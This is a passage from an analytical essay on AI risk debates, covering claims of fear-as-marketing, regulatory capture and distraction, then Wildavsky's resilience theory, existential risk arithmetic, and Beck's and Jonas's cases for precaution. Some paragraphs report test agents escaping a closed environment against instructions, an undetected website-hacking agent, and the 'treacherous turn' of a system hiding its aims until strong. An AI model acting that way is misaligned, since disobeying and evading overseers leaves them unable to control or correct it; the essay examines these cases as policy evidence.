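Weiss-Blatt and colleagues had made a similar charge in 2024, from a very different political position. They distinguish two kinds of promoter. "Panic-as-a-Business" covers campaigners who believe AI will wipe people out and want all resources to go into preventing it. "AI Panic Marketing" covers companies that in effect advertise a godlike machine and their efforts to tame it. Their examples of marketing include OpenAI head Sam Altman's description of the worst case as "lights out for all of us" and a *New York Times* profile of Anthropic's anxious staff,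 published the day the company launched its chatbot Claude 2.

Critics of the campaigners point to their funding. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, had received $665.8 million in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making body, was the main funder in 2022 of the Center for AI Safety, which organised the later statement on extinction. The campaigners therefore had an income to protect, but this doesn't show that anyone invented the danger to raise money. A donor also has a different interest from a company that takes money in.

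There is little evidence that fear sells AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, while talk of extinction was spreading. But Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, offer a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT impressed investors and the same progress alarmed other people. They add that powerful industries, such as tobacco and energy, have usually played down the harm they do. If warning that a product might kill everyone were an obviously good way to sell it, more industries would have tried it.

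Philip Ball accepts much of the inverted panic thesis but doesn't assume that the people raising alarms are insincere. In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) says alarmism may be a form of salesmanship, but he thinks Jacob Coxon left Anthropic out of real worry and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate in good faith. In the later *Prospect* essay, Ball suggests that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. This explanation is more plausible than a marketing plot, and it makes the industry much more like Furedi's believers in the millennium bug than Glassner's sellers of soap.

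Glassner's account fits better when something has gone wrong and people are looking for a culprit. He complained that journalists blamed road deaths on demented drivers while ignoring crowded roads and lax gun laws. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a closed environment got onto the internet and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Many news reports said the system had gone rogue. Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who blamed the company because its engineers had switched off the usual safeguards against hacking and accidentally left a route to the internet open. Luccioni and LaCroix likewise object that talk of rogue agents made a corporate security failure look like a quirk of machine behaviour.

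As with the hacked Australian website, blaming the company only partly explains what happened. Mitchell explains how the agents were able to get out, but a safety inspector would also want to know why they did so when, by Coxon's account, the engineers had instructed them not to.

### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for instance by backing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" in his essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*. In October 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation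 that he thought was hurting start-ups.

Clark's "creature" is a good example of what Luccioni and LaCroix mean by an imaginary version of commercial software. Luccioni and LaCroix make the charge of regulatory capture more carefully than Sacks did, arguing that licences, thresholds based on computing power and expensive compliance procedures may favour the big laboratories over small companies and open-source developers, depending on how lawmakers design them. They also worry that if people treat AI as a unique threat that only specialists understand, industry insiders will end up making decisions about energy, land and jobs that belong to voters.

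Sacks's charge has to be checked one rule at a time. The law at the centre of the quarrel was California's SB 53, which Anthropic had supported. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed out in the company's defence. Because the law burdens Anthropic and largely spares start-ups, it would be a poor way to crush them. It could still help Anthropic a little against large rivals, if Anthropic already did most of what the law requires and those rivals did not. A licence that every developer had to buy before training a model would fit Sacks's accusation much better.

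The critics who make this charge also want opposite policies. Sacks wanted fewer AI rules. Luccioni and LaCroix want courts and regulators to apply existing law on negligence, consumer protection, competition and copyright, and they want new laws aimed at particular uses. Even if Anthropic's motives were as Sacks described, a legislator could not choose between these policies on that basis.

### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

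The distraction argument, which applies Glassner's idea of misdirection to AI, is that people neglect the harm AI is already doing while they worry about extinction. Ball lists fraud, child sexual abuse images, copyright breaches and deepfakes that subvert elections. Luccioni and LaCroix add strained power grids, water use, surveillance and worker exploitation. Ball also cites the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that talk of existential threats may create a smokescreen "whether intentionally or not". The argument could therefore be true even if everyone who warns of extinction is sincere.

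Swoboda and colleagues break the argument into premises. The first is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future systems. The second is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

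They find little support for most of this. Executives dominated policy debates in other industries long before anyone feared AI, so their money and position are a more likely cause. They note that Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed several bills against deepfakes and other current problems in 2024 but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and funding for organisations in the field, had held steady or grown. They concede some trade-offs. For example, a regulator who worries about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while somebody who worries about extinction may think that a waste of effort.

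Attention to present harms can rise every year and still be lower than it would have been if nobody had mentioned extinction, so this evidence does not show whether talk of extinction reduces that attention. An experiment can test this by showing some people the alarming message and comparing them with similar people who did not see it.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, published in PNAS in 2025. Some participants read headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its possible benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about present harms. Overall, participants were much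 more worried about present harms than about extinction.

The survey result is strong evidence against one version of the argument, in which people have a fixed amount of worry and fear of extinction uses it up. It is weaker evidence against Glassner's version. Mothers Against Drunk Driving lost airtime, and a news programme has a fixed number of minutes even if its viewers can worry about two things at once. Legislators' time and research grants are limited too. Reading a few headlines in a survey also differs from living through years of coverage. Testing Glassner's version would require counting stories, bills and grants before and after a burst of extinction talk such as the one in September 2026.

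The events that Luccioni and LaCroix describe do not look much like distraction. In the autumn of 2026, just after that burst, data centres were among the most bipartisan issues in the American midterm elections. Places including New York State, San Francisco and Thailand had paused data centre construction. Posters at protests against AI showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for how much water chatbots use. Fear of one thing may have increased anger about the others. Luccioni and LaCroix worry that such protests still help the companies by treating AI as a single powerful force, but this complaint is more about confusion than neglect.

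### Motives and truth

One of Glassner's own cases shows how little we can learn about whether a claim is true from the motive behind it. In the 1990s, American opponents of abortion claimed that it caused breast cancer. Two 1995 studies seemed to support them, estimating that abortion raised the risk by 30 and 23 per cent. Joel Brind, who led one study, turned out to be an anti-abortion activist who had done the work to give legislators a reason to require warnings. Polly Newcomb, the epidemiologist who led the other, told reporters that the result might be misleading, because women with cancer may be more willing than healthy women to tell researchers about an abortion.

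Brind's motive was a good reason to check his work, but it could not show that he was wrong. Newcomb's study had also suggested a link between abortion and breast cancer. In 1997 researchers in Copenhagen settled the matter with Denmark's compulsory registers, which don't rely on what women choose to report. They compared 281,000 women who had had abortions with 1.2 million who had not, and found no difference in breast cancer rates.

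A motive does change how strongly a person's warning counts as evidence. To use invented numbers, suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some danger is real. If a company would warn of it nine times in ten whether it was real or not, its warning carries no information, and the listener should stay at 10 per cent. People who treat an interested warning as a sign of safety make the mistake of going below that. Now suppose a researcher would have to give up a good job to speak out, and would do so 60 per cent of the time if the danger was real and 10 per cent of the time if it was not. That warning should raise the listener's estimate to 40 per cent.

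Several people who warn about AI are more like the researcher. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to talk more freely about the dangers, and Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field, signed both 2023 letters. Swoboda and colleagues note that many academics and others who do not share the executives' interests also signed the statement on extinction. These people can also gain from their warnings, since a warning can bring fame and a field that studies a danger needs people to take it seriously. Their warnings are not fully independent either, because many of them know each other and have read the same books. Still, marketing explains Altman's warnings much better than Hinton's.

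The critics have interests as well. Risto Uuk, one of the people who found the distraction argument weak, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. Taylor Barkley, who co-wrote the technopanic paper, directs public policy at the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technology. Dismissing every argument from an interested party would leave very few arguments on either side.

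Ball's better objection is that knowing how AI systems work does not make the people who build them good at forecasting the end of civilisation. Ball also complains that nobody seemed curious about how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate. An interviewer could have asked what would have to happen for AI to kill everyone, how likely each step was, and what evidence would lower his estimate. Hubinger's answers would have been more useful to viewers than anything about his employer's marketing.

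## Wildavsky on chosen dangers and trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky's explanation of fear doesn't depend on a society that has lost its nerve, as Furedi's does, or on people who profit from alarm, as Glassner's does. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), he and the anthropologist Mary Douglas argued that groups fear the things that help them defend their own way of life. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky made the separate policy argument that societies discover what is safe mainly by trying things and correcting their mistakes. Either argument could be right without the other. Groups might choose their fears for political reasons and still choose real dangers, and experiment might be the best way to become safer even if everybody's fears were accurate.

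### Choosing what to fear

Nobody can worry about every danger at once, so people have to choose. Douglas and Wildavsky thought that people choose as members of groups, and focus on dangers they can blame on somebody they already oppose. Wildavsky gave examples in an interview, Phillips's *Aaron Wildavsky*. He said a socially conservative group will accept a mining disaster as part of progress but expect a plague to punish people who break God's rules about sex. A left-wing group will see no danger in casual contact with someone who has AIDS, yet insist that one molecule of a carcinogen will cause cancer.

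The left-wing group was right that AIDS does not spread through casual contact. Its politics may explain why it believed this so readily, but doctors established the fact by studying how people caught the disease.

Douglas sorted ways of life by two measures. "Group" measures how far a community controls its members' lives, and "grid" measures how far fixed ranks and roles determine what each person may do. Hierarchists accept a lot of both and fear disorder and disobedience. Individualists want little of either and fear interference with free bargaining. Egalitarians are loyal to the group but dislike rank, so they fear dangers that the rich and powerful impose on everyone else.

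Douglas and Wildavsky wrote mainly about air pollution and nuclear power, but their scheme extends easily to AI. A hierarchist would worry about systems that ignore their operators, and about criminals or foreign states having powerful models, but would worry less about the same models in a licensed laboratory. An individualist would worry about regulation and state surveillance. An egalitarian would see a few rich companies imposing danger on everybody else, and would talk about lost jobs, biased decisions and data centres in poor districts. Fear of extinction could fit a hierarchist's worldview, as the worst result of AI disobeying its operators, or an egalitarian's, as the worst harm companies could do to everybody else. It fits an individualist's worldview least, because nearly every remedy involves government limits on what people can build.

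Some of the AI dispute fits this theory. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, was afraid of what state regulation would do to start-ups, while Luccioni and LaCroix are afraid of what the big companies will do to voters and workers. The people who build AI fit the theory badly. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio owe their fame to the technology, so the theory would lead us to expect them to play down its dangers, but they are among the people who know most about it and they are very afraid. The nuclear experts Wildavsky described to Phillips were not. He said that about 95 per cent of nuclear engineers and physicists thought nuclear power safe enough, while perhaps 60 per cent of the public was wary of it and 99 per cent of the public-interest lobbies opposed it. He concluded that knowing about a technology had no bearing on whether people accepted its risks, but these rough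 figures fit the opposite conclusion just as well, because the people who knew most were the least afraid.

A defender who answered that Hinton must have been an egalitarian all along would be inferring his outlook from the fear it was meant to explain. Critics have long called the theory circular for this reason. When researchers avoid this problem by measuring people's outlooks separately in surveys, the outlooks explain a modest part of the differences in what people fear.

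The theory also explains why some people worry little about risk. If egalitarians exaggerate the dangers of industry because they dislike capitalism, we should expect individualists to understate them because they like it. That gives a reason to suspect Wildavsky's own judgment, since he admired capitalism and thought environmentalists were trying to drive companies out of business. It gives the same reason to suspect the judgment of anyone who opposes regulation and finds AI harmless.

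Wildavsky was more original about the language of risk. He told Phillips that risk used to go along with a job or an opportunity, but that people now increasingly describe it as something outsiders impose on them. Calling a risk involuntary already implies that it is unacceptable, so "the classification is the decision". Jacob Coxon classifies the risk from AI as involuntary when he uses the phrase "gambling with our lives". Wildavsky was right that such phrases have political effects, but they can also be accurate. When a laboratory's staff agree to its experiments, they do not consent on behalf of people who live nearby or elsewhere in the world.

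### Trial without error

In the spring of 1979, the Three Mile Island nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Wildavsky had recently written an article called "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All", and readers could fairly ask whether the accident had refuted it. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) replied that people learn by making errors and overcoming them, and that a rule allowing no trials without a guarantee against error would forbid anything new. He thought such a rule would have prevented the steam engine.

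*Searching for Safety* turned this into a choice between two strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means preventing predicted harms. In the chapter *Anticipation Versus Resilience*, Wildavsky describes it as "a mode of control by a central mind" and gives the example of a ban on selling certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm, recover and learn from it. For example, a biomedical industry is resilient if it can create new drugs when new diseases appear.

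"Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise" (Short 1990), a long review of the book and several others, sets out three principles behind the case for resilience. One is that nobody can be certain what a new thing will do. Another is that the same objects bring both safety and harm. Wildavsky liked to illustrate this with the potato, which makes poison to ward off predators. He told Phillips that a rational potato would put its poison in the skin, where the vitamins are. Chlorinated drinking water likewise contains a weak carcinogen, but people drink it because untreated water is worse. Nobody can sort things into safe and dangerous and ban the dangerous ones, so societies have to search for better mixtures of safety and harm.

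Under the remaining principle, the "rule of sacrifice", a whole system stays stable only if its parts can take risks and fail. For example, companies go bankrupt and the economy adapts. Wildavsky added that backup parts help only if they fail independently of the parts they are meant to replace, a condition Short calls critical.

A society that tries to prevent dangers spends money it cannot recover, and many of those dangers will never arrive. Wildavsky said he had asked various people whether anybody had predicted anything important in his lifetime, such as the computer revolution, nuclear warfare or feminism, and the answer was no. Nuclear warfare is a poor example, because H. G. Wells had described atomic war in 1914, in the novel from which Malik took King Egbert. Still, a government in 1914 had no way to know which novelists' predictions would prove correct.

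He also complained that regulators add a safety margin at every step of a calculation that may have 200 steps. A margin of 5 per cent at each step would multiply the final estimate by about 17,000 (1.05 to the power of 200). Marchant and Stevens (2017), in *Resilience*, cite a finding that estimates of the risk from dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, could differ 1,600-fold on the same experimental evidence, depending on the assumptions used. Any long argument about AI has this problem, whether someone chose each step to alarm or to reassure.

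Wildavsky accepted prevention under strict conditions. In the chapter on the two strategies, he treats resilience as the worse choice only when people know what danger is coming, when, how and on what scale, and then "act as indicated". In the interview he added that the remedy must not be worse than the disease, and gave public-health measures as a case where prevention is right. Short reduces the conditions to two: how predictable the change is and how well people know what to do about it.

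| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The danger is predictable** | Anticipation | More resilience, less anticipation |
| **The danger is unpredictable** | More resilience, less anticipation | Resilience |

Wildavsky preferred resilience even when only one condition held, because a clumsy attempt at prevention could do more harm than good. If a government is sure that an earthquake will come but cannot stop it, for instance, it would do better to train rescue teams.

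These conditions all concern knowledge, but ten years earlier Wildavsky and Weiner (1978), in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, had raised a different one, the chance of recovery. They imagined a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause a catastrophe. Such a society, they wrote, "would need to anticipate difficulties from which we could not recover". But they also warned that a society could use up its resources on evils that never happen in order to forestall the few that would destroy it, because the nightmares that might occur are potentially limitless. Wildavsky had therefore described the main exception to his theory, and his reason for keeping it narrow, before he wrote the book.

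### Richer is safer

Resilience costs money, so Wildavsky saw economic growth as a safety measure. In *Wealthier Is Healthier* (1980), Wildavsky ranked countries by income and found that people in richer ones had fewer accidents, less illness and longer lives, except at the very top of the ranking. The same pattern held among groups of Americans. In *Richer is Safer* (1981), Wildavsky reported that almost every increase in wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with an increase in safety from accident and disease, and that in the United Kingdom people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age.

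Wildavsky argues that wealth helps a society respond to dangers nobody has foreseen. When AIDS appeared, no government could have had a remedy ready, but countries with a strong biotechnology industry could start looking for one. *Searching for Safety*, as quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, also compares the 1971 Los Angeles earthquake, which killed few people, with a slightly weaker one the next year in Managua, Nicaragua, which "killed tens of thousands". The usual estimates for Managua run from about 4,000 to 11,000, so Wildavsky's figure was too high, but the difference between the two cities was still very large. If wealth saves lives in this way, a safety rule that makes a country poorer also causes deaths, though nobody can identify the victims.

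In a review of *Searching for Safety*, Katzman (1988) agreed that richer societies are safer on average but doubted that a little more wealth always makes a rich society a little safer. Utah was poorer than Nevada, but its people lived much longer. In 1997 life expectancy was 74.8 years in Jamaica and 76.7 in the United States, although American income per head was more than eight times as high. In *Fallacy 2*, Revesz and Livermore (2017) call it a questionable assumption that the correlation between wealth and health is causal. Poor health could explain part of the correlation, because sick people find it harder to earn money.

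Short's more damaging point is that some of the safety Wildavsky credits to growth came from anticipation. Governments monitored public health, and scientists discovered existing hazards. Those discoveries improved both prevention and recovery, so the record of the last century does not favour one strategy over the other as clearly as Wildavsky thought.

For AI, the claim that richer is safer is strongest where the benefit is specific. For example, delaying a system that finds new antibiotics could lead to deaths, and somebody might be able to roughly estimate how many. The claim is a much weaker reason to hurry every kind of AI, because a rich country may gain very little safety from getting somewhat richer a year sooner.

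### Resilience as AI policy

Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, who teach law at Arizona State University, applied Wildavsky's argument to AI in 2017, citing him for the idea of searching for safety. They sorted ways of governing technology by whether they act before or after harm, and by whether they permit or prohibit. They thought risk analysis suited new chemicals, because laboratories can test them; precaution suited research that makes a flu virus more contagious; and liability, which lets victims sue, suited crashes involving self-driving cars. For AI, they chose resilience. They considered the fear that a superintelligence would destroy mankind too "diffuse and distant" to justify giving up AI's benefits, and recommended watching for early signs of trouble and building in "kill switches" that could shut down a harmful system.

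Their reasoning would now allow a different answer on AI. They wanted precaution for the flu virus because its escape could be catastrophic and irreversible, and they accepted that the case for acting beforehand is much stronger for such risks. They didn't treat AI the same way, largely because the danger looked remote in 2017. Since then, agents that OpenAI was testing have escaped a closed environment and entered another company's systems. This was far from human extinction, but loss of control on a small scale is no longer a remote prospect.

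A kill switch also works only if somebody notices the problem and reaches it in time. The agent that hacked an Australian government website went undetected for months. A company that has published a model for anyone to download cannot recall the copies.

Resilience of this sort takes a good deal of preparation before an accident. Marchant and Stevens list laws that expire unless legislators renew them, product recalls, backup systems, stockpiles, and rules that make a company show it could pay for the damage it might cause. So a person who asks governments to require monitoring and shutdown plans for AI may be asking for resilience, even if an opponent calls it precaution. Wildavsky himself relied far more on markets, and called capitalism the best process known for learning from mistakes.

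Adam Thierer, one of the critics of "technopanic", stays closer to Wildavsky. In the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), he quotes Wildavsky's remark that people who must know beforehand how everything will turn out cannot do anything. Thierer wants the law to treat an AI system as innocent until proven guilty, and to rely on courts, recalls and consumer protection when something goes wrong. He argues that advance regulation restricts harmless products and misses harms that nobody foresaw. He adds that regulators seldom correct their mistakes, citing a 2017 Deloitte survey which found that 68 per cent of American federal regulations had never been updated.

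Thierer allows exceptions, but he would apply the strictest controls only when the potential harms are "highly probable, tangible, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic, or directly threatening to life and limb". Whether extinction from AI qualifies depends on how the "or" is read. It qualifies if one item on the list is enough, since it would be irreversible and catastrophic, but if a harm must also be highly probable, it fails on most people's estimates, including Hinton's. Thierer thinks autonomous weapons pass the test. He also demands that critics prove a risk through cost-benefit analysis, which is hard to do for an event that has never happened.

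Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argued in 2024 that ordinary risk management does not suit generative AI, because nobody can list all the possible outcomes and their odds. The economist Frank Knight distinguished calculable risk from uncertainty in 1921, and Short thinks the distinction is critical to Wildavsky's case. But defenders of precaution also base their argument on uncertainty. When the odds are unknown, it is harder to know what to prevent and harder to trust experiments, so uncertainty does not settle which strategy to use.

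In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also recommend resilience, drawing on Marchant and Stevens. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to spread through the economy over decades, which would leave time to learn from accidents. They oppose confining powerful models to a few trusted companies, because a society that relied on this would have weak defences if the models leaked. They would rather strengthen the likely targets of attacks, for instance by improving the filters that catch fraudulent emails.

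This is close to what Wildavsky wrote about energy in 1979. He wanted a variety of sources so that no single failure could do too much harm, and said he would limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. AI as companies now sell it may not meet his condition for useful backups, because if thousands of hospitals and banks depend on the same two or three models, one flaw can hit all of them together. A follower of Wildavsky might then want the government to limit how far any one model spreads, though few of his admirers propose this.

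Michael Lind's case for using existing law, made during the September 2026 dispute, depends mostly on action after harm has occurred. Marchant and Stevens explain why that can be too late even when nobody fears extinction. Hundreds of thousands of workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer, from asbestos, and money could not make up for it. Marchant and Stevens conclude that prevention would have been far better. Victims of a new technology may also be unable to prove what hurt them, or may find that the company has gone bankrupt. Lind allows for some modification of the law, and it would need modifying to address these problems.

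Wildavsky would have been dissatisfied with existing law for the opposite reason. He thought American courts had moved from punishing proven fault towards strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless. In his view, this made lawsuits work like regulation, because firms withheld products to avoid being sued. Katzman found the complaint surprising, since a legal system that compensates victims is itself a source of resilience.

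Trial and error works only if people find out about the errors. Short objects that companies' short-term interests have often conflicted with the kind of trial and error that makes people safer, that governments lie and conceal information, and that Wildavsky says little about who gets hurt while everyone else learns. Similar objections apply to AI companies that keep their methods secret and test their products on the public. The remedy for secrecy is fairly modest, because a law that makes companies report accidents does not stop any trial and lets their rivals learn from the result.

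### A failure nobody survives

In a 2002 paper on existential risks, Nick Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot deal with them, because people learn from an error by surviving it and nobody would survive an existential catastrophe. Wildavsky's rule of sacrifice has the same limit, since the parts of a system can take risks on behalf of the whole only if the whole can survive the failure of a part.

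Even a small chance of ruin, meaning a failure that ends everything, adds up quickly over repeated trials. Suppose each trial of a technology carries a 1 per cent chance of ruin. The chance of surviving 100 trials is then 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. People may learn a great deal from smaller failures along the way, and may make the technology cheaper, more useful and less prone to minor accidents, but this improves their chance of survival only if it also lowers the chance of ruin.

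What they learn might lower it, though, and the answer then changes a lot.

| Chance of ruin in the first trial | What learning does to that chance | Chance of surviving 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Nothing | 37% |
| 1 in 100 | Cuts it by a tenth after each trial | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Nothing | 99% |

A defender of Wildavsky can therefore make two replies. The first is that the 1 per cent is an assumption, and the arithmetic matters only once somebody has shown that ruin is a real possibility. Otherwise the same calculation would rule out any experiment that someone could imagine ending terribly, including the atom-smashing that worried the scholars in Glasgow. The second is that small failures may come first, and people may learn enough from them to avoid the large one.

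Wildavsky is right to demand evidence, but his standard is too strict for deciding which dangers to prevent. If people had to know what would happen, when, how and on what scale, they could never act to prevent an unprecedented danger, even a real one. Baum (2015), in *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, points out that threats are seldom completely unknown. During the Black Death, Venetians knew that something was spreading the disease, though they had never heard of bacteria. Baum considers superintelligent AI less well known than the plague was, and less suited to resilience. A reasonable test would require a plausible account of how ruin could come about and some evidence for the steps in it.

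The safety record of earlier technologies is weaker evidence about extinction risk than it looks. Wildavsky argued that society keeps getting safer despite a constant supply of new hazards, so the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. This is sensible for hazards that kill some people, because the deaths appear in the statistics, but no surviving society can have its own extinction in its statistics. If every new technology carried a 1 per cent chance of extinction, a society would still have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first ten, and its record would then show no sign of the risk.

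Wildavsky insisted that inaction has its own dangers, and a second calculation allows for them. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year, so that a year's delay would lose a million lives. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about one in 8,000. An opponent of delay would have to argue that the danger is smaller than this, or that waiting a year would not reduce it. The second argument is often the better one, because a year in which nobody learns anything about safety only postpones the danger.

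Events have given some support to the second reply, that small failures come first. The agents that got out of OpenAI's test environment did limited damage, and engineers had a chance to find out what had gone wrong. Such a warning helps only if it resembles the larger failure and people notice it and act on it before the next trial. A system could also behave well while it was weak and badly only once it was strong, a possibility that Bostrom called the "treacherous turn". Its early record would then be reassuring but no guide to its later behaviour. In that case, learning would not change the chance of ruin, as in the first row of the table.

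In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that leaving everything to recovery would overload society's capacity to respond, and that a society should guard against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils and deal with the rest as they came. His later advice, quoted by Short, was to "sample the unknown in small doses". Most uses of AI are small doses, since a bad translation program or AI tutor harms a limited number of people and its makers can fix it. A system that could copy itself beyond anyone's reach, or help somebody make a contagious virus, might not be a small dose. For such systems, Wildavsky's exception for the most dangerous evils allows strict tests before release, provided that those who want the tests can say what they are testing for.

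## The case for precaution about AI

Wildavsky allowed strict prevention as an exception, for the few dangers a society might not survive. Ulrich Beck thought such dangers had stopped being exceptional. In "On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution", the opening chapter of *Risk Society*, he wrote that "the exceptional condition threatens to become the norm". If he was right, the institutions that handle ordinary accidents, such as insurers and courts, will fail when people need them most, so it makes sense to act before the harm occurs.

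### How well AI fits Beck's argument

Beck claimed that the typical manufactured risk is imperceptible, crosses borders, cannot be insured, and leaves nobody accountable. He had nuclear power and chemical pollution in mind. AI partly fits this description.

Nobody can see or smell what an AI system can do. A model that could help someone make a virus looks the same on a screen as one that could not, so the public depends on expert testers, as it depended on physicists after Chernobyl. Dangerous capabilities are in one way harder to detect than radiation, because a Geiger counter measures the radiation itself, while a test of an AI system only records how it behaved during the test. Everyday harms are much easier to notice, since people know when they have lost a job or a data centre has gone up next door.

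Beck illustrated how hazards cross borders with Norway and Sweden, where trees were dying although neither country had much heavily polluting industry. A copied AI model crosses borders more easily than fallout. But a company has to train the model before anyone can copy it, and training the most powerful models takes large data centres that a government can find and inspect, so national laws still have some effect. Beck also described a "boomerang effect", in which a hazard eventually harms the people who produced it or profited from it. Human extinction caused by AI would fit this description, since it would also kill the people who built the AI. Many everyday harms never reach the people who caused them. The owners of a noisy data centre, for example, seldom live beside it.

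Beck overstated the case when he wrote that nuclear plants "are not privately insured or insurable". American operators do buy private cover, but only up to a limit, and a federal law of 1957 caps what the industry has to pay after an accident. Beck (2006) made the point better in *Living in the world risk society*, arguing that industrial societies accepted accidents because money could make up for them, but that it cannot make up for some kinds of damage. Following the French scholar François Ewald, he argued that prevention has to take over where compensation fails.

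This part of the argument applies well to AI. An insurer can price a chatbot's small mistakes because they are frequent and each costs little. It would struggle to price a flaw that hit thousands of customers on the same day, since insurance works only if most customers don't claim at once. No policy could cover human extinction, because nobody would be left to pay or make a claim.

The argument about blame fits AI less well. Beck's *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* uses the phrase "organized irresponsibility" for a situation in which scientists, businesses and governments all help to produce a hazard and all have official duties, yet none has to answer for the result. Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility in a similar way after its chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.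 In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected this and made the airline pay. AI also involves fewer possible culprits than air pollution, since only a handful of companies train the most powerful models, while thousands of chimneys may contribute to the death of a forest. But blame becomes harder to assign when one firm builds a product on another firm's model and a customer then alters it.

### Staging a danger

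Beck argued in his later work that a risk exists only in people's expectations. In the 2006 lecture he defined risk as "the anticipation of catastrophe", so a catastrophe that has already happened is no longer a risk. Somebody therefore has to make a risk vivid with images, stories and news reports before anyone will act. Without these, Beck said, "risks are nothing at all". He called this process staging, but he did not mean that the risks were faked.

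One of his examples was CFCs, gases that manufacturers had used as coolants for about 45 years before the chemists Rowland and Molina proposed in 1974 that they were destroying the ozone layer. People who owned refrigerators could not have detected this themselves.

Defenders of AI worry can answer the complaint that the warnings are theatrical by pointing out that a warning about something that has never happened has to appeal to the imagination, whether or not it is true. Beck also answered people who see such fears as a luxury, with a story about a British conference. A colleague there told him that the risk society had a "German taste" of security and wealth, and that Britain could not afford to be one. A couple of months later, the mad cow disease crisis broke out in Britain.

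But staging works just as well for a false danger. Beck knew this, and gave the Iraq war as an example of a government acting on what it could not know. He accepted that the line between "rationality and hysteria" becomes blurred, and that politicians tend to overreact because voters punish them more for missing a disaster than for overreacting. Furedi would agree with all of that, but he tends to leave out Beck's further point that assuming there was no danger in Iraq would also have meant relying on ignorance.

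Beck went too far when he said it was irrelevant whether the world is objectively safer than before. He argued that expecting disaster creates pressure to act either way, which may be true of politics, but a government choosing between several dangers presented to it still needs to know which are real.

Beck's questions in *World at Risk* about the power to define risks are more useful here: who decides whether a product is hazardous, what counts as proof, and who has the right to demand information from whom. AI companies know most about their own systems and control much of what outsiders can see. A law that gave independent examiners access to these systems would help whichever side was right, because the examiners could expose an exaggerated danger as easily as a hidden one.

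### Listening to the bad forecast

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas argued that people had gained the power to end human life but could not predict the effects of using it. He recommended a "heuristics of fear", in which people deliberately imagine what a technology could destroy, because they often learn what they value only when they see it threatened. He also argued that when everything is at stake, people should give the bad forecast more weight than the good one.

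Jonas argued that evolution proceeds by small steps and can tolerate mistakes, whereas technology takes large steps quickly. He added that people are free to start a technology but find it hard to stop once it gathers momentum. His main reason for precaution was moral. He held that nobody may stake the existence of humanity merely to make life better, although people may gamble with what is theirs, and a statesman may sometimes risk a nation's future to save it from destruction.

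Under Jonas's rule, neither the cures nor the prosperity that many AI enthusiasts promise could justify a real risk of extinction, however likely those benefits were. But he set no lower limit on how likely the catastrophe had to be. He told readers to treat it as certain when making decisions, even if it was doubtful and merely possible, which is what Furedi calls possibilistic thinking. The rule also depends on only one side having a terrible forecast, because someone who thinks humanity will need AI to survive an engineered plague could claim Jonas's exception for desperate cases.

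Jonas also wondered whether a well-meaning tyranny might impose the necessary sacrifices better than a democracy could. Kenan Malik's "Egbert manoeuvre" describes the same temptation.

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argued that the main obstacle to averting a disaster is that people often know it is coming and still cannot believe it. Henri Bergson recalled that before 1914 a European war had seemed both probable and impossible. In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), Dupuy proposed "enlightened doomsaying", which means treating the catastrophe as fated so that it seems real enough for people to avert it.

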